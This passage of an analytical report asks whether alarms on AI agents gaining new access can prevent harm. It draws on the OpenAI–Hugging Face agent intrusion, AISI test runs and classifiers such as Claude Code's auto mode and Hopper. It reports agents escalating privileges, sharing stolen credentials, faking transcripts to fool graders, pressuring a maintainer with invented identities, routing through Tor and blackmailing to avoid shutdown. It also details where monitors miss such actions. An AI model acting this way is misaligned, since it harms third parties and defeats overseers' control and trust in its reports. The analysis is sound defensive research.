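| 7 July | | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Internet access again, and a new message board | No response reported |
| 10 July | 14 Hugging Face user credentials that somebody had left exposed online | No response reported |
| 11 July | Hugging Face's production secrets, then the ability to run commands on its servers | No response reported |
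| 12–13 July | Administrator-level access to Hugging Face clusters, and private source code | No response reported |
| 19 July | Administrator access to one of OpenAI's own clusters | An alert, and a stop to the runs five and a half hours later |

Hugging Face, the target of the intrusion, also reconstructed the same events. Its reconstruction, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), covers 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, when its security team cut the agents' network access. It includes about 17,600 actions, most of them in a single day.

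Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July, when the company did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned of its part in the attack only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

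### How much warning there was

The first confirmed theft of Hugging Face's secrets happened at 04:38 on 11 July. The lead time depends on which earlier event it is measured from.

| Starting event | Days before the first theft |
|---|---|
| Agents first write a file to the package server, 20 April | 81.9 |
| First internet access through the server, 26 May | 45.4 |
| Administrator access to the server, 26 June | 14.3 |
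| Internet access regained, 8 July | 3.2 |
| Hugging Face credentials found, 10 July | 0.8 |

The figure of 82 days is almost meaningless, because an agent writing a file to a server looks like a precursor only in hindsight. The access gained in May and June is a better candidate, but the rebuild on 6 July removed it, so the agents couldn't have used it against Hugging Face. An unbroken sequence began on 8 July, and three days is the fairest figure for it. Even the 19 hours after the agents found the credentials would have been plenty of time for a person to read an alert and stop the runs.

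The lead time also depends on which event counts as the harm. On 9 July, 32 hours after regaining internet access, agents broke into a customer's application on the cloud service Modal. The lead time falls by more than half if it is measured to that intrusion. If using a stranger's credentials also counts as harm, there was almost no warning, because the agent that found the 14 credentials on 10 July checked what the accounts could do before it posted them on the message board.

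Once inside Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They downloaded private source code about 33 hours after the first command. Each gain in access again came before a larger loss, but all this happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

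### Did the signal fail, or the response?

Mostly the response, although OpenAI also had no alarm on the thing that mattered most.

Agents obtained administrator access on the evening of 26 June and created two administrator accounts within about twenty minutes. Investigators later used the server's records to date these events to the minute. But the alert the next day was for network scanning, and staff found the administrator-level compromise only on 5 July, nine days after it began. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. One plausible reason is that agents in a hacking test are expected to scan the network. A new administrator account would have been much harder to dismiss as part of the test, so a simple alarm on access might have worked better here than the scanning alert.

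The staff who handled the June alert worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and to reach other systems. Another team had seen some of this in May. But the leaders who dealt with the outage in July didn't know about the message board or realise why it mattered.

OpenAI took the server offline on the day of the outage, revoked the agents' credentials, and blocked the flaw that had given them administrator access. It had a rebuilt server running by the next morning. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. However, two days later the agents had a new board and another way out.

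OpenAI treated the expansion as a software flaw and repaired it, but the expansion was also evidence about how the agents behaved. The repair reduced the access the agents already had, but they could still gain more through flaws that nobody had found yet. Some of the agents that resumed work also came from a model trained while the first message board and internet route existed. An alarm on expansion would therefore have helped only if it had led someone to ask why agents were looking for a way out.

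At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI received an alert much closer to a true expansion signal, about unusual identity-related requests from roles belonging to the package server. At 14:43, 2 hours and 40 minutes later, agents were reading 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's stores, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

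OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets a stricter rule for the most severe alerts from the company's monitoring of agents' written reasoning. Responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A similar rule would have stopped the runs on 19 July before agents read the secrets, if someone had classed the alert as severe. The post also says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report published the same day says only that they could have.

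OpenAI also says that its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring, so the incident is an easy test. "More than a day" before the breach could still be after the break-in on Modal. The page would also have helped only if the person who received it had acted differently from the staff on 27 June.

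### One board, hundreds of agents

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives a count of agents that includes those that did nothing wrong, which incident reports rarely do. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack started, more than 90% took part.

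Reaching the board was itself an expansion, since it gave an agent other agents' credentials, tools and help. The figures are better evidence of how quickly access spreads through a group than of how often expansion leads to harm. Expansion seemed to predict harm extremely well, but the 700 cases were hardly independent, because one agent found the credentials and posted them, and a few coordinators assigned work to the rest. If that one agent had failed, the same 1,200 agents might have expanded their options in the same way and left Hugging Face alone.

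Lead time can also differ greatly between agents in the same incident. The earliest members of the board were active for more than two days before the first theft. Agents that arrived during the attack joined it very soon after finding the board. Monitoring each agent separately would have given almost no warning about these latecomers, but monitoring the board itself would have detected the credentials 19 hours before the theft.

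Some agents read the board and refused to take part, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling the activity "clearly unethical." These agents had still gained options, because working credentials were now in their context, so an alarm on expansion would go off for them as well as for the attackers.

The agents' motives fit the earlier finding that blocked tasks encourage expansion. The 898 ExploitGym tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of them are probably impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Many agents had already worked out the answer they were supposed to extract, but wrongly believed that a grader would check how they had got it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

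The incident also raises doubts about whether the trajectory is a reliable record. Agents developed ways to make their transcripts show one command while another ran, in order to deceive a grader they imagined. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All were small, obvious tests, but subtler cases would have been harder to find. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These findings are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received. Either way, the incident is another reason to compare the trajectory with logs kept outside the agent's sandbox.

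### The UK AI Security Institute's runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident two weeks later. It gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, in 122 runs across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs.

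In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, and they made no attempt to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's systems. Counting the machines and credentials the agents held at the start would have shown nothing unusual about the runs that went wrong.

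Their options did grow in smaller ways. The agent created accounts under false names, and later agents found and reused some of what it had left behind. The agent also began sending traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. The Tor traffic exposed it. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* points out that this traffic looked strange because the agents already had legitimate internet access and no obvious need for Tor.

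The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed the traffic on the morning of 28 July, after the agent had submitted its code to the project. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, a far better response than OpenAI's, but the alert came too late to prevent the attempt. AISI says general security monitoring picked up the traffic, and a monitor watching the evaluation as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

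It is also hard to separate expansion from harm in this case. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the agent could have gained access to the computers of people who installed it. Gaining that access would have been both the expansion and the harm, so an alarm would have had to go off at an earlier step, such as the creation of the first false account.

### Harms within existing access

Agents can cause harm without first expanding their options. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent deleted remote branches (separate lines of work in a shared code repository). Anthropic has also described an agent that tried to kill a large number of running processes at once. Neither agent needed new access, so a monitor of credentials and network paths would have had no expansion to detect beforehand.

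The blackmail experiments Anthropic published in June 2025 are harder to classify. In one scenario, models acting as an email assistant at a fictional company read messages revealing that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Models from several developers often responded by threatening to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. They sent the threat from an email account the experimenters had given them.

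The agent's permissions were the same before and after it read those messages, so a permission graph would not change. But the agent could now make a credible threat, which it couldn't have done an hour earlier. A measure based on what the agent knows, like the version of POWER that counts only the plans an agent is aware of, could in principle rise at that point. However, it would also rise all day during ordinary office work, because nearly every mailbox contains something that somebody would prefer to keep private.

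Part of the OpenAI incident belongs here too. The agents built their first message board without exploiting a flaw, using a shared credential that OpenAI had issued to them for downloading software. The volume of their activity on the server caused the outage on 4 July. They had administrator access by then, but agents with ordinary permission to write files can also overload a server.

### How many harms the signal could catch

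Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the share of harms that an expansion signal could catch, but the recorded cases show where it would miss some.

| Case | Access that grew before the harm | Where it left a trace | Time from gain to harm | What people did in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Internet route, then user credentials | Server records, message board, trajectories | 3.2 days from the internet route | Nothing reported |
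| OpenAI's secrets store, July 2026 | Administrator access to the package server | Security alert | 2 hours 40 minutes from the alert | Began to investigate |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token from an unrelated file | Trajectory | Seconds | Nothing |
| AISI runs, July 2026 | False accounts and a new network path | Network monitoring | Alert came after the attempt | Stopped all runs within an hour of the alert |
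| Deleted branches | None | | | |
| Blackmail experiments | None, apart from information | | | |

For the signal to prevent a harm, the agent's access must grow first, the growth must leave enough time to respond, the monitor must detect it, and somebody must act on the alarm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 of 100 harms follow a gain in access and 40 of those leave enough time. If the monitor detects 36 of the 40 and responders act correctly on three quarters of the alarms, the signal prevents 27 of the 100 harms. Even an excellent detector may therefore prevent only a minority of harms. In the Hugging Face case, access grew early enough to leave time to respond, and the main failure was in acting on the alarm.

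An automatic check on each command would raise the second number, because it could stop cases like PocketOS. A check that looked only for new access wouldn't help with the deleted branches.

### Why published incidents can't settle the question

Companies publish incident reports because something went wrong. You can use a collection of these reports to estimate what share of harmful incidents followed an expansion of access. Someone deciding whether to respond to an alarm instead needs to know what share of expansions cause harm.

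The share of harms preceded by expansion can be very different from the share of expansions followed by harm. Suppose agents gain unexpected access in 500 of 10,000 trajectories. Ten trajectories end in harm, and in eight of those the agent gained access first. In the ten incident reports, expansion came before 80% of harms, but an alarm on every expansion would be followed by harm only 1.6% of the time. If the agents had gained access in 5,000 trajectories, the ten reports could be the same, but harm would follow only 0.16% of alarms, which would make the alarm almost worthless.

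According to OpenAI's records, agents had unauthorised internet access in late May, and a team inside the company noticed. The public learned of it in August, because other agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Without that attack, the May expansion might have stayed known only to the people who saw it, as expansions that lead to no serious harm usually do.

Incidents also have to be discovered before they can be recorded, and conspicuous ones are easier to discover. An outage exposed the agents' administrator access in July, Tor traffic exposed the AISI runs, and Hugging Face noticed that somebody was in its systems. If an agent takes a key and misuses it without attracting attention, the incident may never be recorded.

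The lead times change with how much a company discloses. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared a 23-page reconstruction from the victim with a short list from OpenAI. Around then, The Decoder reported that at least a week had passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its models were responsible. The technical report later dated the first disallowed internet access to 26 May, which makes the gap 55 days. Investigators who look further back will usually find something earlier, and in a long enough record they will find an apparent precursor to almost anything.

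The best study of the incident has the same problem. Wijk and colleagues worked mostly from transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for traces of the main message board. This was a sensible way to study the attack, but it leaves out agents that gained access by some other means and then finished their tasks. Their investigation did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern.

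AISI's review comes closer to what is needed because it covered all 122 runs, including the 112 in which staff found no unauthorised action. But the staff recorded actions that went beyond the test, and didn't count how often agents gained an account, a credential or a network path. OpenAI searched millions of past trajectories for misbehaviour and found that agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on. It hasn't said how many of those probes gained anything, or what share of the successful ones led to harm.

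## False alarms on legitimate work

Even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms, because ordinary tasks need new access all the time and harmful steps are rare. This is good reason to doubt the fourth premise, that legitimate work expands an agent's options rarely enough for real warnings to stand out.

Nobody appears to have published a false-positive rate for an alarm triggered by option-set expansion itself. The closest evidence comes from Claude Code's auto mode, which checks whether an agent's next action is authorised, and Hopper, which looks for intruders moving between a company's machines.

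### Why honest work expands options

Logging in to a website can give an agent access to hundreds of pages in a single step. All 137 logins in the empowerment experiment were like this, and the task required every one. Installing a package gives a coding agent new programs to run. An agent setting up a server may have to request a role that can create servers, and the new server may come with its own account.

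Often nobody knows at the start what access a task will need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* points out that the authority an agent needs can change as the work reveals new subgoals. A fixed set of permissions that covers every task will often be too large for any one of them.

If the build in the running example needs a file from the storage bucket, an ideal alarm would stay silent when the agent takes the first key and go off when it takes the second, which the repair doesn't need.

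On another task, such as repairing a fault in the payment service, the team might want the agent to use the second key. *SkillScope* (2026), which studies packaged instructions and code added to agents, similarly notes that the same action can be legitimate under one task and over-privileged under another. A fixed list of forbidden resources can't account for this difference between tasks.

Agents also take more access than they need without doing harm. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. An alarm on such a choice is correct if the operator wants to enforce minimal access, but a nuisance if the operator only wants to prevent harm.

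### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), argued that false alarms are what limits an intrusion detector, because attacks make up such a small share of what it examines. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is real is

P(harm | alarm) = P(harm) × P(alarm | harm) / P(alarm)

where P(alarm) includes both true and false alarms. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector flagged all 20 of those records, it could flag only about 1 in 100,000 of the harmless ones if two thirds of its alarms were to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

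The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose agents make a million tool calls, 100 of them harmful, and a detector flags 0.4% of the harmless calls and 83% of the harmful ones. Anthropic has published these rates for auto mode.

| | Harmful calls | Harmless calls |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 83 | about 4,000 |
| No alarm | 17 | about 995,900 |

About 2% of the alarms are real. Catching every harmful call would raise this share to only 2.4%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall nearly fiftyfold, from 0.4% to about 1 in 12,000.

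The base rate of 1 harmful call in 10,000 is an assumption. At 1 in 100, about two thirds of the alarms would be real. An alarm is therefore much more likely to be real where misbehaviour is common, as in the hacking tests OpenAI was running, than in routine office work.

Counting sessions instead of calls doesn't help much. If calls are independent, a session of 200 harmless calls has a 55% chance (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰) of at least one false alarm. Suppose the million calls came from 5,000 sessions of 200 calls, and the harmful calls fell in 100 different sessions. Alarms would occur in about 2,700 harmless sessions and 92 harmful ones, so about 3% of the sessions with an alarm would contain harm.

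False alarms probably cluster, though, because an agent that keeps working on the same deployment script will keep setting off the same rule. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a denial by auto mode, and some of those denials were presumably correct. At 0.4% per call, sessions of only 26 independent calls would produce that many. Clustering, short sessions, or a large share of calls that skip the classifier could explain why the figure is so far below 55%.

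Whether thousands of false alarms are tolerable depends on who has to respond to them. Axelsson knew of no experiments on security staff, but drew on studies of workplaces such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators will have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

False alarms take less effort to handle when the response is automatic. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry. Auto mode escalates to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A security team would struggle to investigate all 4,000 false alarms in the example above, but with automatic blocking they would add less than one retry per session on average over the 5,000 sessions.

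### Auto mode's results

Auto mode allows some actions without a check, including file reads and edits inside the project. A classifier checks the rest, such as shell commands and web requests, in two stages. First, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier then reviews the same information and writes out its reasoning before deciding.

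Anthropic evaluated this on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Size | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions from real sessions | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

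The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter would have stopped. With the filter alone, the million calls in the earlier example would have produced about 85,000 false alarms. The 17% miss rate is rough because it represents only about nine misses, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. SafeMCP's 1% over-blocking rate counts whole requests, while auto mode's 0.4% counts single calls, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

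In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants a proposed code change tidied, but hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the branch's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Consent to new access is at least as hard to interpret. A team that tells the coding agent to get the file from the bucket hasn't agreed to let it use everything else the first key gives access to.

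Two of the actions that auto mode is meant to block are clear cases of expansion. One is searching for other tokens after an authentication error, which auto mode blocks because those tokens may belong to a different task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the other, in which a user asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The user had asked for an expansion, so an alarm on every new role would have gone off even if the agent had chosen a read-only billing role. The problem was that the role would have granted more access than the user requested.

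Auto mode makes exceptions for the most common legitimate expansions. By default, it allows standard login procedures and lets the agent install packages that the project already lists.

However, auto mode judges actions and doesn't measure expansion. If the coding agent opens the configuration file with its built-in file reader, that action skips the classifier. The classifier doesn't receive the results of tool calls either, so it can't detect that a key has appeared. It can first flag a problem when the agent puts the key in a command. Auto mode's error rates are therefore evidence of how hard it is to judge authorisation, not of how often access grows during legitimate work.

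### Outside tests of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests involving software operations in which the user's aim is clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the level of risk isn't. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions, partly because the classifier never checks file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all 253 actions. Among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

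The 31.9% false-positive rate is about eighty times Anthropic's 0.4%. Ji and colleagues say their higher miss rate reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, and the same is probably true of the false positives. AmPermBench consists of borderline cases, while ordinary traffic is mostly easy ones. An alarm on option-set expansion would also be triggered by many borderline cases, because it goes off when an agent gains access that somebody may or may not have approved. Its false-positive rate in those cases could be closer to 31.9% than to 0.4%. The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then.

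In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested defences on calls the agent never made. For each of 97 harmless tasks for an office and banking assistant, they generated calls that the task didn't need, such as a payment to an unknown account, and recorded which ones each defence would allow. Auto mode left open 30% of this unneeded access, weighted by potential harm, compared with 8% to 11% for four other defences using the same model to make decisions. But it refused only 4 to 8 of 316 calls that the tasks entitled the agent to make, while two of the other defences refused about 30% of them. Auto mode's low rate of false alarms seems to come partly from being lenient.

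Other classifiers err towards blocking legitimate work. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a small language model labelled 200 authorisation cases that experts had already labelled. It disagreed with the experts 17 times, and in 16 of those it blocked something they considered lawful.

Some false alarms occur because the text of a command doesn't show what the command will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 dangerous coding tasks and a safe version of each. The user's request and the agent's command were the same in both versions, but in the dangerous one the tool that the command ran also deleted or overwrote a file. A language model that read the conversation and the command blocked 61.8% of the safe versions. Asking the model to predict the command's effects reduced harm but didn't change that rate.

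The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox, gives the model a short report of what happened, and then keeps or undoes the result. Caper blocked 1.0% of the twins. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% without any approval step. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier in Claude Code, with the same underlying model, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% and false blocks fell from 3.9% to 2.0%.

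This is strong evidence that better information can reduce misses and false alarms together. Caper's report also records when a command reads a protected credential file or prints text that looks like a key, so it could capture some expansions as they happen. The sandbox has no network access, though, so it could show that the coding agent had read the first key but not what the key opens on the company's real systems.

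### How well people review requests

A program that can't determine whether new access is authorised can ask the user. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. High approval rates don't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. If 1 request in 10,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of requests.

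In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

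The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so engineers may be more careful with their own systems. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably explains why auto mode did so much better here than on AmPermBench. Anthropic sells the product it tested, and the announcement gives no updated false-positive rate. Even so, 13.6% is so low that routine approval by users is a poor safeguard.

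Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because people choose the mode to suit the work. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who normally uses auto mode but checks each call by hand when working on production infrastructure. Harm may therefore be more common in manual sessions partly because they involve riskier work.

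### Permission creep

People who tire of permission prompts often turn them off. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off.

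Security staff call this kind of build-up permission creep. Someone grants access to finish one task, nobody removes it, and it then applies to every later task. If a monitor counts everything a standing rule permits as authorised, it will find no gap between an agent's access and its authorised access. If it bases its expectations on past sessions, it will treat a lot of growth as normal. Either way, it will raise fewer false alarms, but only because it no longer detects growth that nobody really considered.

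Auto mode suspends the broadest rules until the user switches to another mode. It has been the default mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). This should limit the effect of existing rules, although it doesn't remove them.

### Hopper's nine alarms a day

Hopper comes closer than auto mode to measuring expansion. Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021), in *Hopper*, describe a system that reads the login records of a company's internal machines and links the logins into paths. A path is suspicious if it meets two conditions:

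1. At some point the person switches to credentials that aren't their own.
2. The path reaches a machine that this person hasn't used in the past 30 days.

If the records don't show clearly whether a switch took place, Hopper scores how unusual each path is and raises an alarm only for the most unusual ones. The security team sets a daily limit on these alarms based on how many it can handle.

The researchers ran Hopper on 15 months of records from Dropbox, using the first two months as history. It detected 309 of 327 attacks (94.5%), all of them simulated except for one exercise by Dropbox's own attack team. It raised 3,560 false alarms on 2.94 million logins over 396 days, or about 9 a day. An earlier system raised almost 28,000 false alarms while detecting the same number of attacks.

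Requiring a new credential greatly reduces the number of alarms. Hopper produced about 270 a month, whereas an alarm on every login with no recent history between the user and the machines involved would have produced more than 1,600. Most new access in a company is harmless, because people cover for colleagues, return from holiday or use a service they rarely need. New access through somebody else's credential is much less common.

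Even so, many of the remaining alarms came from authorised expansion. Among the 2,216 false alarms with a clear switch of credentials, 41.5% came from administrators setting up laptops for new owners, and about 10% from users working through special service accounts. Before raising any alarms, Hopper had also set aside about 170,000 paths that matched known harmless patterns, mostly new or newly configured machines and service accounts. Someone at Dropbox had to identify those patterns, and an operator of AI agents would have to identify the harmless patterns in its own system.

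Dropbox had found no real attacks of this kind, so the researchers counted every alarm as false except those from the exercise. The detector might still be worth having, even though it would be almost useless by Axelsson's standard, because a team can investigate nine alarms a day and the harm from one missed intruder can far outweigh that work. But this depends on staff continuing to take the alarms seriously after months without a real one.

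Hopper's approach would need changes for AI agents. An employee has a personal account and a history of machines they use, while an agent often works through its user's account and may start a new kind of task every day. Hopper also detects a credential only when someone logs in with it. In the running example, it would miss the agent reading the first key and raise an alarm when the agent used that key to open the bucket, which the team wanted the agent to be able to do.

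### Separating authorised from unauthorised expansion

There are at least six ways to decide whether an expansion is authorised. The table shows how each would treat the two keys when the build needs a file from the bucket.

| Test | First key, which the build needs | Second key, which it doesn't | When the answer arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared task scope | False alarm | Alarm | Before use |
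| Necessity | Silent | Alarm | After extra runs of the task |
| Similar tasks | Silent if past repairs used it | Alarm | Before use |
| Sensitivity | Silent | Alarm | Before use |
| Return of access | Silent if the agent gives it up | Alarm if the agent keeps it | After the task |
| Asking the user | Approval | Refusal, if the user reads the question | Before use |

A team can declare what a task covers and treat everything else as unauthorised. The declaration for the build repair would probably list only the code repository, the build logs and the test runner, because nobody knew about the missing file. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* proposes computing such a list for every task, which was never practical for human employees.

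False alarms can leave legitimate work unfinished. Sharma and colleagues tested a defence called AC4A, in which a language model writes the policy before the agent starts, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 85.6% to 50.5%. Another defence, Progent, updates its policy as results arrive. It left open about as much unneeded access as AC4A, but 87.6% of tasks were completed, the same as with no defence. Updating the policy therefore seems much better than fixing it in advance, although text planted by an attacker might influence the updates. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also warns that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for a broader scope than the user intended.

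A necessity test removes a permission and runs the task again. *Aletheia* (2026) does this for the permissions requested for coding agents in a code repository's rules, and flags a permission as suspicious if the task still succeeds without it. In the running example, the agent could repair the build without the second key but not without the first, so the test classifies both correctly. But it needs an extra run for each key, and the result comes too late to stop the original agent. Agents also vary from run to run, so a single success or failure may be luck.

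Sometimes either of two kinds of access is enough for a task. If a public website also has the missing file, the agent needs either the first key or a route to that website, but the test would mark each as unnecessary because the other is enough. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. It found more than one smallest sufficient set of permissions for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's online services, and for 3.2% of Google tasks. Even when a task requires access, a team may not consent to it, because it may prefer a broken build to an agent with access to its customers' data.

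An agent's access can be compared with what was used in similar past tasks. If 30 of the last 100 build repairs opened the bucket and none opened the payment service, only the key to the payment service stands out. The main drawback is that past behaviour becomes the standard even where it reflects permission creep. The comparison also flags honest but unusual tasks.

Sharma and colleagues added history to Permission Assistant, a defence that predicts whether a user would allow a call. This cut the unneeded access it left open from 8.1% to 2.2%, but it also cut the number of tasks for which the defence allowed every required call from 82 to 64 out of 92. The history came from the correct answers for other tasks, so a company's real records would probably work less well.

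An alarm based on sensitivity goes off only for large gains. With the weights used earlier for the permission graph and a threshold of 10, only the second key would set it off. But sensitivity measures how much damage access could do, regardless of whether anyone approved it. The alarm would therefore go off every day for an agent assigned to the payment service, and it would never go off for an agent that read a colleague's unimportant private files.

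Ready-made sensitivity scales can also be too coarse. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* found that Microsoft's scale puts a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (separate functions of the service) at the same level as one that reaches 11. Sharma and colleagues separate payments from harmless reads more clearly by weighting calls at 1, 3, 9 or 27, depending on whether they are reversible and whether they affect other people or money.

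The return-of-access test checks whether the agent gives up its access when it has finished. If it fetches the file and then gives up the first key, the expansion was probably part of the task. If it copies the key into its notes, the team should ask why. The test is easy to run and directly counters permission creep. But an agent that deletes a key from a file may still have it in its context, so only revoking the key ends the access. An agent may also keep a key through carelessness, with no plans to use it. And the test can come too late to prevent harm, as it would have at PocketOS, where the database was gone before the agent finished.

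Only the user or the team can say for certain what they authorised, so asking them should be the most accurate test, but it takes attention, which runs out quickly. How they are asked may also matter. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but a question such as "May I use the key in this configuration file, which also opens the secrets store?" would probably get more thought than the fiftieth request to run a command.

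It makes sense to run the tests that take less effort first and question users only about the remaining cases. Suppose a sensitivity test cleared 95% of the false alarms in the earlier example and kept 90% of the real alarms. About 200 false alarms and 75 real ones would remain, so 27% of alarms would be real instead of 2%, and users would answer 275 questions per million calls instead of more than 4,000. The actual improvement would probably be smaller, because different tests are likely to misclassify some of the same cases.
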